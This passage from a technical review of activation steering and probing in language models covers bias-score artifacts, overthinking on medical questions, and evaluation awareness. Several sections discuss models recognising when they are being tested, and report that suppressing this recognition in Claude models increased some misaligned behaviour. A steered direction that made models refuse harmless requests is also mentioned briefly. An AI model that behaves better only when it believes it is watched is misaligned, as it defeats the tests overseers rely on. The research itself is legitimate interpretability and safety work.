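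The 96.3% is largely to be expected. For small changes, a vector affects the letters' logits only through its overlap with the gradients, so almost any vector would lose its effect on letters without this part. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random vector would have less than half a percent of its squared length in so few dimensions. The difference in means therefore overlaps strongly with the directions that affect which letter the model chooses.

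When the researchers computed the direction from the hidden state at the end of the scenario, before the model saw the options, the effect on letters fell by 98.3%, but the new vector also had little effect on meaning. Averaging the directions from all six keys worked better. It shifted the balance towards meaning in every model, and the effect on meaning was now larger than the effect on letters in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen. The averaged vector had a smaller effect under the original key (1.26 instead of 4.62) but a larger effect when the models answered in words.

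Even a vector that passes such tests may not change a model's free-form replies. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but it did not increase refusals in free-form replies. The sycophancy vector made free-form replies more sycophantic, but it did not shift the models towards the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions.

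### Whether steering recreates a natural state

A steering vector could work by putting the model into the state it normally reaches when it performs a task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with two tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

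Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a word to convert. Each also had a shuffled version, in which the same outputs followed the wrong inputs, such as "dog" followed by "gato" and "cat" by "perro". Averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads over correct prompts gave a steering vector. Adding this vector at the last token of a shuffled prompt made the right answer more likely.

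If steering works by recreating the natural state, copying in the state from the correct prompt at the same layer should work too, and the vector should still work when shortened to the length of the natural difference between the two states. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The table gives the change in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, as a fraction of the change from copying in the last token's natural state at every remaining layer.

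| Intervention on the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at every remaining layer | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector at full length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector at full length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

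Both predictions failed. The natural state at one layer and the shortened vector each had less than 2% of the reference effect. The full vector was specific to its task in Llama but not in Qwen, where a vector for another task had at least as large an effect.

The choice of layer probably explains much of this. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but built them from the outputs of attention heads in later layers. In an ordinary run, the last token may get information about the task only from those heads, so its natural state at layer 7 or 8 would contain little of it. Copying in the natural state just after those heads would be a fairer test. The earlier tokens also still came from the shuffled prompt, so later heads could bring the wrong pairings back to the last token. The results show that these vectors did not recreate the natural state where they were added, but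 not whether vectors added elsewhere would.

Shih and colleagues also added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer, leaving in place any changes it had caused in between. In all fourteen cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the layers in between had not quickly produced a lasting effect that no longer depended on the vector. In another experiment, they reassigned the output labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models mostly answered according to the new labels, but the vector's effect did not switch with the labels, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results.

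### A stored value that the next operation uses

Shih and colleagues also showed a case where editing a hidden state clearly changed what the model computed from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the hidden state at the current bit's token to represent the opposite value, while the text still showed the original bit.

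A simplified version of the task shows how to tell whether the model uses the edited value. Suppose the text says 1, the edit changes the stored value to 0, and the next move either keeps or flips the bit.

| Next move | Next bit if the edit has no effect | Next bit if the model uses the edited value | Next bit if the edit only promotes the output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |

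The last two columns are the same for "keep" and differ for "flip", so the researcher needs "flip" to tell a changed value from a changed output.

In two versions of the real task, the model's next bit matched the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random dimensions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the next bit changed accordingly. When they copied in a hidden state from another run in which a different bit had come next, the model followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time, so it was not just repeating that run's continuation. One or two dimensions were enough for the full effect. A fine-tuned Mistral model matched the edited value 93% and 94% of the time.

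Shih and colleagues call such a stored value a register. Training the models to write out the intermediate states created the register, and models trained only on the final answers performed near chance. The experiment shows that a hidden state can hold a variable that later computation updates by a known rule, but not that models ordinarily store difficulty or answerability this way.

Some attributes of questions allow a similar test. When Variengien and Winsor transplanted a request for a city into a prompt with another story, the model named the city from that story. Changing the story changes the answer that the same transplanted request should produce, just as changing the move did here. An ordinary pretrained model can therefore also use a transplanted value in a later operation.

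Changing the output as intended did not show whether an intervention had edited the register. In one version of the task, Shih and colleagues also built a steering vector from attention-head outputs. It produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions they had used to edit the register. The rest did not change the register directly, though later layers might have converted it into such a change.

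### A lower bias score from fewer answers

A steering vector can also improve a score by changing how often the model answers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, October 2026) examined vectors meant to reduce stereotyping on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Each question offers an answer that fits a stereotype, one that does not, and "unknown". In ambiguous questions, "unknown" is correct because the context does not settle the answer, while in the others the context identifies the right person.

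For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

s = a(2p − 1)

where a is the share of questions on which the model picks a person, and p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If a model answers 90% of the questions and 70% of its answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it then answers only 50% with the same preference, the score falls to 0.20. A model that never answers gets a perfect score of 0.

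Li and colleagues computed the difference in means between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B as

h′ = h − α(w·h)w

Setting α = 1 gives directional ablation. The main test used α = 8, which reverses the component along w and makes it seven times as long. The score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. The score for the other questions, which counts only those the model answers, fell in 8 categories, by 0.020 on average.

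The table shows four categories. The preference among answered questions, 2p − 1, comes from dividing the score by the share answered.

| Category | Share answered, before and after | Score, before and after | Preference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 84.5% → 48.5% | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 |
| Age | 97.9% → 65.2% | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Socioeconomic status | 89.2% → 54.2% | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.42 → 0.04 |
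| Race and ethnicity | 90.7% → 90.0% | 0.076 → 0.017 | 0.08 → 0.02 |

For religion, the score fell slightly although the model's answers became more stereotyped, because it answered far fewer questions. For race and ethnicity, the answer rate hardly changed, so almost all of the fall came from the answers themselves. If only the answer rates had changed, the average score over all 11 categories would have fallen by 0.042, about 30% of the actual fall. The rest need not be a change in preference, because steering also changes which questions the model answers, and it may have been less biased on the remaining questions from the start.

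In a test of six categories, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where abstaining more would be an improvement, but also on 20.8% of questions where the context settled the answer. Most of these errors on settled questions were in the religion and gender identity categories. On settled questions about religion, 83.2% of answers changed to "unknown" and accuracy was only 8.4% after steering. In the other four categories, an average of about 2% of answers to settled questions changed to "unknown".

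These results come from a severe intervention. With α = 8, a setting Li and colleagues call a stress test, the same method raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 11.6 to 57.4 in one test and to 101.3 in another. Across 99 combinations of settings, the answer rate explained a median of 4% of the change in how often the model gave stereotyped answers, but more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations.

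Steering can change a model's preferences while barely changing its answer rate. In Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the score for settled questions in all six categories tested, and the answer rate barely changed in five of them. The lower score did not always mean less bias, because in five of the six categories the model now preferred answers that went against the stereotype, and the score ended up further from zero than before.

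The problem arises only when a benchmark has an option to abstain. On StereoSet, where the third option is an unrelated sentence, steering did not noticeably change how often models chose that option. On BBQ, an instruction to abstain lowered the rate of stereotyped answers about age from 52.1% to 32.4% without steering. A study of bias, accuracy or truthfulness should therefore report the answer rate before and after steering, and compare the effect of its vector with that of a prompt that encourages abstention.

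### A ladder of causal claims

Shih and colleagues distinguish between changing an output directly, changing it through later layers, and changing a state that later operations use. The audits suggest two more steps between the second and third.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The vector changes the output | The effect exceeds that of random vectors of the same length |
| It works through later layers | The vector works in the middle of the network, but has much less effect when added just before the output |
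| The effect follows the attribute's meaning | The effect survives new answer letters, words and instructions, and a change in answer rate does not explain it |
| Natural differences along the direction affect the answer | Patching the component along the direction from other real prompts changes the answer |
| Later computation uses the edited value | With the edit fixed, a change in the next operation changes the result as the attribute predicts |

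If a vector for unanswerable questions makes a model abstain more often than random vectors do, that establishes the claim in the first row. To test the claim in the third row, a researcher could ask the model the earlier yes-or-no question about whether the passage lacks the answer, then ask it again with the meanings of "Yes" and "No" reversed. If the vector makes the question seem unanswerable, the model's reply should also reverse.

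For the last row, the researcher could keep the vector fixed and vary the instruction for handling unanswerable questions. One prompt could tell the model to abstain, another to guess and add a warning, and a third to name the missing fact. A vector that changes the model's estimate of answerability should produce whichever behaviour the prompt requests, while one that promotes abstention should produce abstentions under all three prompts. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction passed a small version of this test, since it made models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use and answer "Certainly" when asked whether those requests could cause harm.

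The steps go from weaker to stronger claims, but passing one test does not guarantee passing all those above it in the table. For example, a model might use an edited value correctly even if the vector was much longer than any natural difference. This would show that later layers can use such a value, but the researcher would still need to patch between real prompts to show that natural differences are large enough to matter.

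Testing at one dose is also not enough to name the attribute that a direction represents. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active in text where the model says that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a dose of +500, the model tended to speak like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At +1000, the disclaimers disappeared. A label based on the text that activates the feature would be accurate, but a researcher could not have used it to predict these effects.

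### Usefulness and sensitivity

For a developer who wants a model to abstain on unanswerable questions, a steering vector is useful if the model abstains more on those questions and not on others, and keeps its other abilities. The vector does not need to recreate a natural hidden state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including mean-difference patching, move hidden states outside their natural distribution. They argue that whether this is a problem depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

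An unnatural state produced by steering can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. For example, if those layers depend only on whether a projection score is positive, a score of 50 has the same effect as a score of 5. The steering result is misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary prompts leave inactive, as in the patching illusion, and the researcher takes the result as evidence of how the model normally works.

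The size of the change does not show which of these has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) modified four language models by adding pathways that stayed inactive on all their test prompts, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through an added pathway often produced hidden states closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did. A test later in the network worked better. They restricted MLP neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

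In the original models, without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on such out-of-range values. These interventions included adding up to five times the difference in means. This is some evidence that ordinary steering does not usually rely on inactive pathways, but the test rarely detects pathways that combine normal values in unusual ways. Shih and colleagues' vectors were also much longer, relative to natural differences, than those tested here.

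Steering also measures how sensitive the answer is to a direction, even if natural differences are too small to change it. If the response is roughly proportional to the dose, this sensitivity gives an estimate of a natural difference's effect. Suppose a dose of 10 raises the logit difference in favour of abstaining by 5, and answerable and unanswerable questions differ by 2 along the direction. The natural difference then contributes about 1. In Qwen, Shih and colleagues' full vector was about 77 times the natural length and had an effect of 0.544. Proportionality predicts an effect of 0.007 at the natural length, which is what they measured. In Llama, the prediction is 0.032 and the measured value was 0.017, a difference within the margin of error. The shorter vectors may therefore have failed only because they were short, not because the long ones worked differently.

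## Attributes that can be read but do not steer the answer

Sometimes a probe predicts an attribute well, but steering along the matching direction hardly changes the answer. This result is harder to interpret than successful steering, because steering can fail even when the model uses the attribute. For example, the steering vector may be too short, or no single vector may be able to produce the outcome that the researcher measures.

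### Wrong answers to medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct a type of error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Liu sampled ten answers with written reasoning to each of 10,178 questions. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to the same question were right. Nearly all wrong answers were that long, and 31% of them received the label.

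The label depends almost entirely on the question, although its name suggests a fault in the reasoning. It records whether the model usually answers that question correctly, so it is a yes-or-no version of the success rate that other studies use to measure how hard a question is for a model.

Liu trained a probe to separate overthinking from other wrong answers, using the hidden state at the end of the finished answer. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, while always guessing "other" would be right 66.7% of the time. It detected 34% of overthinking cases and recognised 90% of the rest, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 62%. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Liu compares the 54.4% with the 71.6% and concludes that the signal arises while the model writes. However, the gap is less than half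 as large when both figures are balanced accuracies (54.4% and 62%). A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers had 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then added vectors to the hidden states while the model answered 1,273 test questions. Most of the vectors ran from the average hidden state for a type of failure to the average for correct answers. At a coefficient of 1.5, they were about 17% as long as the hidden state.

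| Vector | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the detected type of failure to correct, at one layer | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| The same at three or five layers | +0.2 and −1.6 |
| From failures in general to correct | −12.1 |
| Weights of probes for the types of failure | −3.0 to −0.4 |
| Weights of the probe for overthinking against correct answers | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Vectors computed at the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
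| Vectors restricted to subspaces of one to five dimensions | −6.2 to +1.8 |

None of the 29 configurations clearly improved accuracy, and neither did nine others on Qwen2.5-7B. Each test has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so a gain of one or two points remains possible. In the runs for which Liu examined the full text, the vectors changed 38 to 56% of answers and shifted the answers towards one option letter.

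The task itself may explain much of this failure. One vector can promote abstention on every question because an abstention has much the same content each time, but the correct option varies between questions, so no fixed vector can encode it. A vector could raise accuracy only by improving the model's reasoning in general, and a signal that an answer is probably wrong does not identify the right one.

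There were also few overthinking errors to correct. Liu had collected the labelled answers at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random, but tested steering at 0.1, where the model mostly got these questions right. The shortage of errors is not the whole explanation, because when Liu repeated one test at 0.8 with 300 questions, the accuracy of individual answers fell by 7.9 points.

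Reading the hidden states was still useful. Liu trained another probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct, and withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than before. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation.

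### The loss after erasure

Liu also tried concept erasure. Liu names LEACE (Belrose et al.) in the abstract, but the experiment ablated a difference-in-means direction at layer 16. Removing this overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 wrong answers and spoiling 177 right ones (p = 0.01 for the imbalance). On a subset of 300 questions, the loss was 3.9 points, while removing random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst across ten directions.

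Liu considers two explanations equally consistent with this loss. The direction may overlap with other information the model needs to answer, or correct reasoning may require the direction itself. The ablation may also have caused the damage by setting every projection score to 0, which could be far from the scores' natural values. The random directions do not control for this well, because a hidden state usually has only a small component along a random direction, so removing it changes little. Setting the score to its average instead of 0 would be a fairer test. The loss therefore shows that the ablation disturbed something the answer depends on, but not that the model uses a representation of overthinking.

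To support the first explanation, Liu measured how much of each vector is specific to one type of failure:

specificity = ‖v − (v·u)u‖² / ‖v‖²

Here v is the vector for one type of failure, and u is the unit vector along the average of the vectors for all three types. The overthinking vector scored 0.119, so 88% of its squared length lay along the shared direction. A refusal vector, which had raised refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, scored 0.999. Liu suggests that a high score may indicate that a direction can steer, but the refusal vector was not part of the average, and a random vector would also score close to 1 without steering anything.

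### Single-layer steering of evaluation context

Probes separate tests from real use well, though perhaps partly by format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B at a single layer and measured how well the models' own verdicts separated the two kinds of prompt. Steering changed the AUROC of these verdicts by at most 0.017.

AUROC is a poor measure of this kind of steering. Suppose a model gives a real request a 20% chance of being a test and an actual test a 40% chance. If steering raises these to 70% and 90%, the model now calls both prompts tests, but the AUROC stays the same because their order has not changed. The share of prompts that the model calls tests would have shown this shift.

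The steering may also have been too weak. The coefficients went up to 1.2, and the study's probes had length one. If the steering vectors did too, the change was tiny for a Gemma model. In Gemma 2 2B, judging by the vectors that Ferrando and colleagues used, a vector of length 1.2 would be only about half a percent as long as the hidden state.

Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers lowered the AUROC of its verdicts by up to 0.123 and changed the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Random vectors had no such effects. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves better when tested. Because the added vectors accumulate, the total dose by the third layer can be nearly three times that of steering at one layer. Testing whether the number of layers matters would require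 a comparison with a triple dose at one layer of the same model.

Single-layer steering can work at higher strengths. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tried steering vectors up to the average length of the hidden states. Another model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the replies showed awareness of being tested. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies.

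The probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead to such remarks. Their rank correlation with the ratings stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Almost all the unsteered ratings were 0, which left little variation to predict, so the weak correlation is compatible with the large effects of steering.

### Steering frontier models

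Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, inhibiting its internal representations of being evaluated (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). The researchers used sparse autoencoder latents and contrasting prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or real, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing these representations made the model mention being tested much less often and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour.

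Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. An assessment of Opus 4.6, excerpted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes increases in the same kinds of behaviour for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 states that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

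Steering clearly changed what Sonnet 4.5 said about tests, but it affected the models' behaviour less consistently. This may be because the models mostly behave well whether or not they recognise a test. The Opus 4.6 assessment raises another possibility, that considering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse. If so, suppressing the representation would also make the model more compliant in real use, and the increase in misaligned behaviour would not show that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. Researchers could check this by applying the same vector while the model responds to harmful requests that it takes to be real.

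### The same vector under two prompts

The effect of a vector can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studied models that answer questions about videos, using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. Each pair has an answerable version and an unanswerable one, in which, for example, a wall hides the outcome or the video ends while dice are still tumbling. The standard prompt did not mention abstention, while the guided prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

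Probes for answerability transferred between types of problem with an AUROC of up to 0.91 in Qwen3-VL-8B, although the researchers picked the best layer for each pair of datasets. The probes did about as well on unanswerable videos for which the model had made up an answer. The researchers then computed differences in means on one dataset and added them at a single layer while the model processed a different dataset.

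The table shows how often three models abstained on answerable questions, before and after steering at a dose of 10 with directions computed under the standard prompt. The last column gives the factor by which steering multiplied the odds of abstaining, which are p / (1 − p) for an abstention rate p.

| Model | Prompt | Abstention rate | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 0% → 1% | Too close to 0 to calculate |
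| Qwen3-VL-8B | Guided | 11% → 54% | × 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3% → 17% | × 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Guided | 25% → 39% | × 1.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Standard | 13% → 50% | × 6.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Guided | 16% → 50% | × 5.3 |

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt stops the internal signal from affecting the output, fully in Qwen, partly in Gemma and not at all in LLaVA. In Qwen, however, subtracting the vector under the standard prompt still reduced abstention on unanswerable videos from 10% to 4%. They infer that the prompt stops the signal only from causing abstention.

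A simpler explanation is that the vector may have changed the odds of abstaining by the same factor under both prompts, with the guided prompt only bringing the model closer to abstaining. If Qwen's true abstention rate under the standard prompt was 0.1%, which would round to 0%, multiplying the odds by 9.5 would raise it to 0.9%, which would round to 1%. In Gemma, the change in odds was larger under the standard prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this prompt partly blocks the vector's effect. Measuring the log-odds of abstaining directly, before the model picks a token, would show whether the prompt changes the vector's effect or only the model's initial odds of abstaining.

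The effect of steering also depended on the dataset used to find the direction. Under the guided prompt, directions from problems with hidden outcomes raised Qwen's abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 75%, while directions from problems with unpredictable outcomes raised it only to 15%. Yet a probe trained on videos with unpredictable outcomes separated answerable videos from unanswerable videos with hidden outcomes at an AUROC of 0.88. The probe used logistic regression at layer 9 and the steering used a difference in means at layer 20, so the method or the layer could explain the contrast.

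### Steering where the answer cannot be read

A vector can also steer the answer when the answer cannot be decoded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average hidden state after prompts with correct examples minus the average after prompts with incorrect ones. To read the answer, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state as if the network ended there.

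Nadaf tried 12 tasks on six models. Steering counted as successful if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. Reading with the logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the right token was among the ten highest-scoring ones more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only steering in 10, only reading in 3, and neither in 1. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time.

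But the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction. The 5.6% came from that layer, so it shows that the unsteered model rarely came close to naming the capital as its next token. We have no reason to expect an answer in the hidden states if the model is not about to give it. The two scores also measured different things, since steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens score covered only the next one. On the task of naming a word's first letter, a reply that repeated the whole word might count as correct.

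Nadaf did not train probes, so these results do not show that the hidden states lacked the information. But a vector need not resemble the answer it produces, since even vectors with over 90% accuracy mostly matched meaningless word fragments in the output vocabulary. Nadaf suggests that these vectors contain an instruction that later layers carry out, much as the hidden states that Variengien and Winsor transplanted contained a request. Liu also took the overthinking direction's matches with unrelated vocabulary words as a sign that it could not steer, but Nadaf's successful vectors would have failed the same check.

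### Telling the explanations apart

A probe may read a correlate of the attribute instead of the attribute itself. If so, it should fail on data where the two vary independently, which none of the other explanations predicts. For the medical questions, a researcher could compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which would hold topic and difficulty constant. Liu computed such a vector from 208 questions that were answered both correctly and incorrectly, to study the effect of temperature, but the list of steering tests does not include it. If a probe trained on such pairs also failed, the original probe had probably been reading features of the question.

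The model may also hold copies of the information at other layers or tokens, which later layers can use to restore the old value. Changing one copy would then have little effect, but changing all of them together would change the answer. A fair comparison keeps the total change in the projection score at the last of these layers the same, so that a larger total change can't explain the difference. Liu's vectors did no better at three or five layers than at one, which is some evidence against copies across neighbouring layers.

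If the direction is entangled with information the model needs for the task, steering should change many answers but introduce about as many errors as it corrects, as steering with most of Liu's vectors did. Poorly chosen vectors could also produce this result, so a more specific test is to swap two hidden states' components along the direction.

| Source of the new component | If the direction is entangled with the task | If only the attribute matters |
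|---|---|---|
| Another question with the same label | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Another question with the other label | Accuracy falls | The answer changes in line with the label |

Unlike ablation, the swap uses only projection scores that occur naturally. Liu's own evidence for entanglement comes from a small non-linear network that changed each hidden state differently. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. The network may have avoided some of the damage done by a fixed vector. But accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across Liu's main runs, so the gain needs to be replicated.

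A wrong dose or site is easier to detect. The test is to replace the whole hidden state with one from a prompt that has the other value of the attribute. If this changes the answer but adding the vector does not, the site works and the problem is the vector or its length. If patching works only at another layer or token, the site was wrong. Liu's successful refusal experiment cannot serve as this check, because it used layers 26 to 28 and coefficients of 2 to 6, whereas most of the medical tests used layers 11 to 19 and coefficients of 0.5 to 3. The dose was probably not too small, since doubling the coefficient of the most promising probe vector turned a gain of 1.5 points into a loss of 3.8.

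The last possibility is that the model does not use the attribute for the behaviour in question. The first check is to change only the attribute in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which requires no access to hidden states. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* did this by presenting harmful requests as real, hypothetical or graded, among other framings. Compliance changed significantly in only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing. Where the framing does not affect compliance, steering has no natural effect to reproduce, so one should expect a null result.

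If the prompt changes the answer, the researcher can take the component along the direction from those same prompts and patch it in at every layer and token where a probe can read the attribute. If this leaves the answer the same but patching the whole states changes it, the model uses something other than this direction. The result applies only to the version of the model tested, because training can change how later layers respond to a direction without making it easier to read. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the peak effect of steering in Olmo3-7B kept growing through the stages of training after supervised fine-tuning, even though the directions for evaluation stayed almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, and the probes separated the prompts about equally well.
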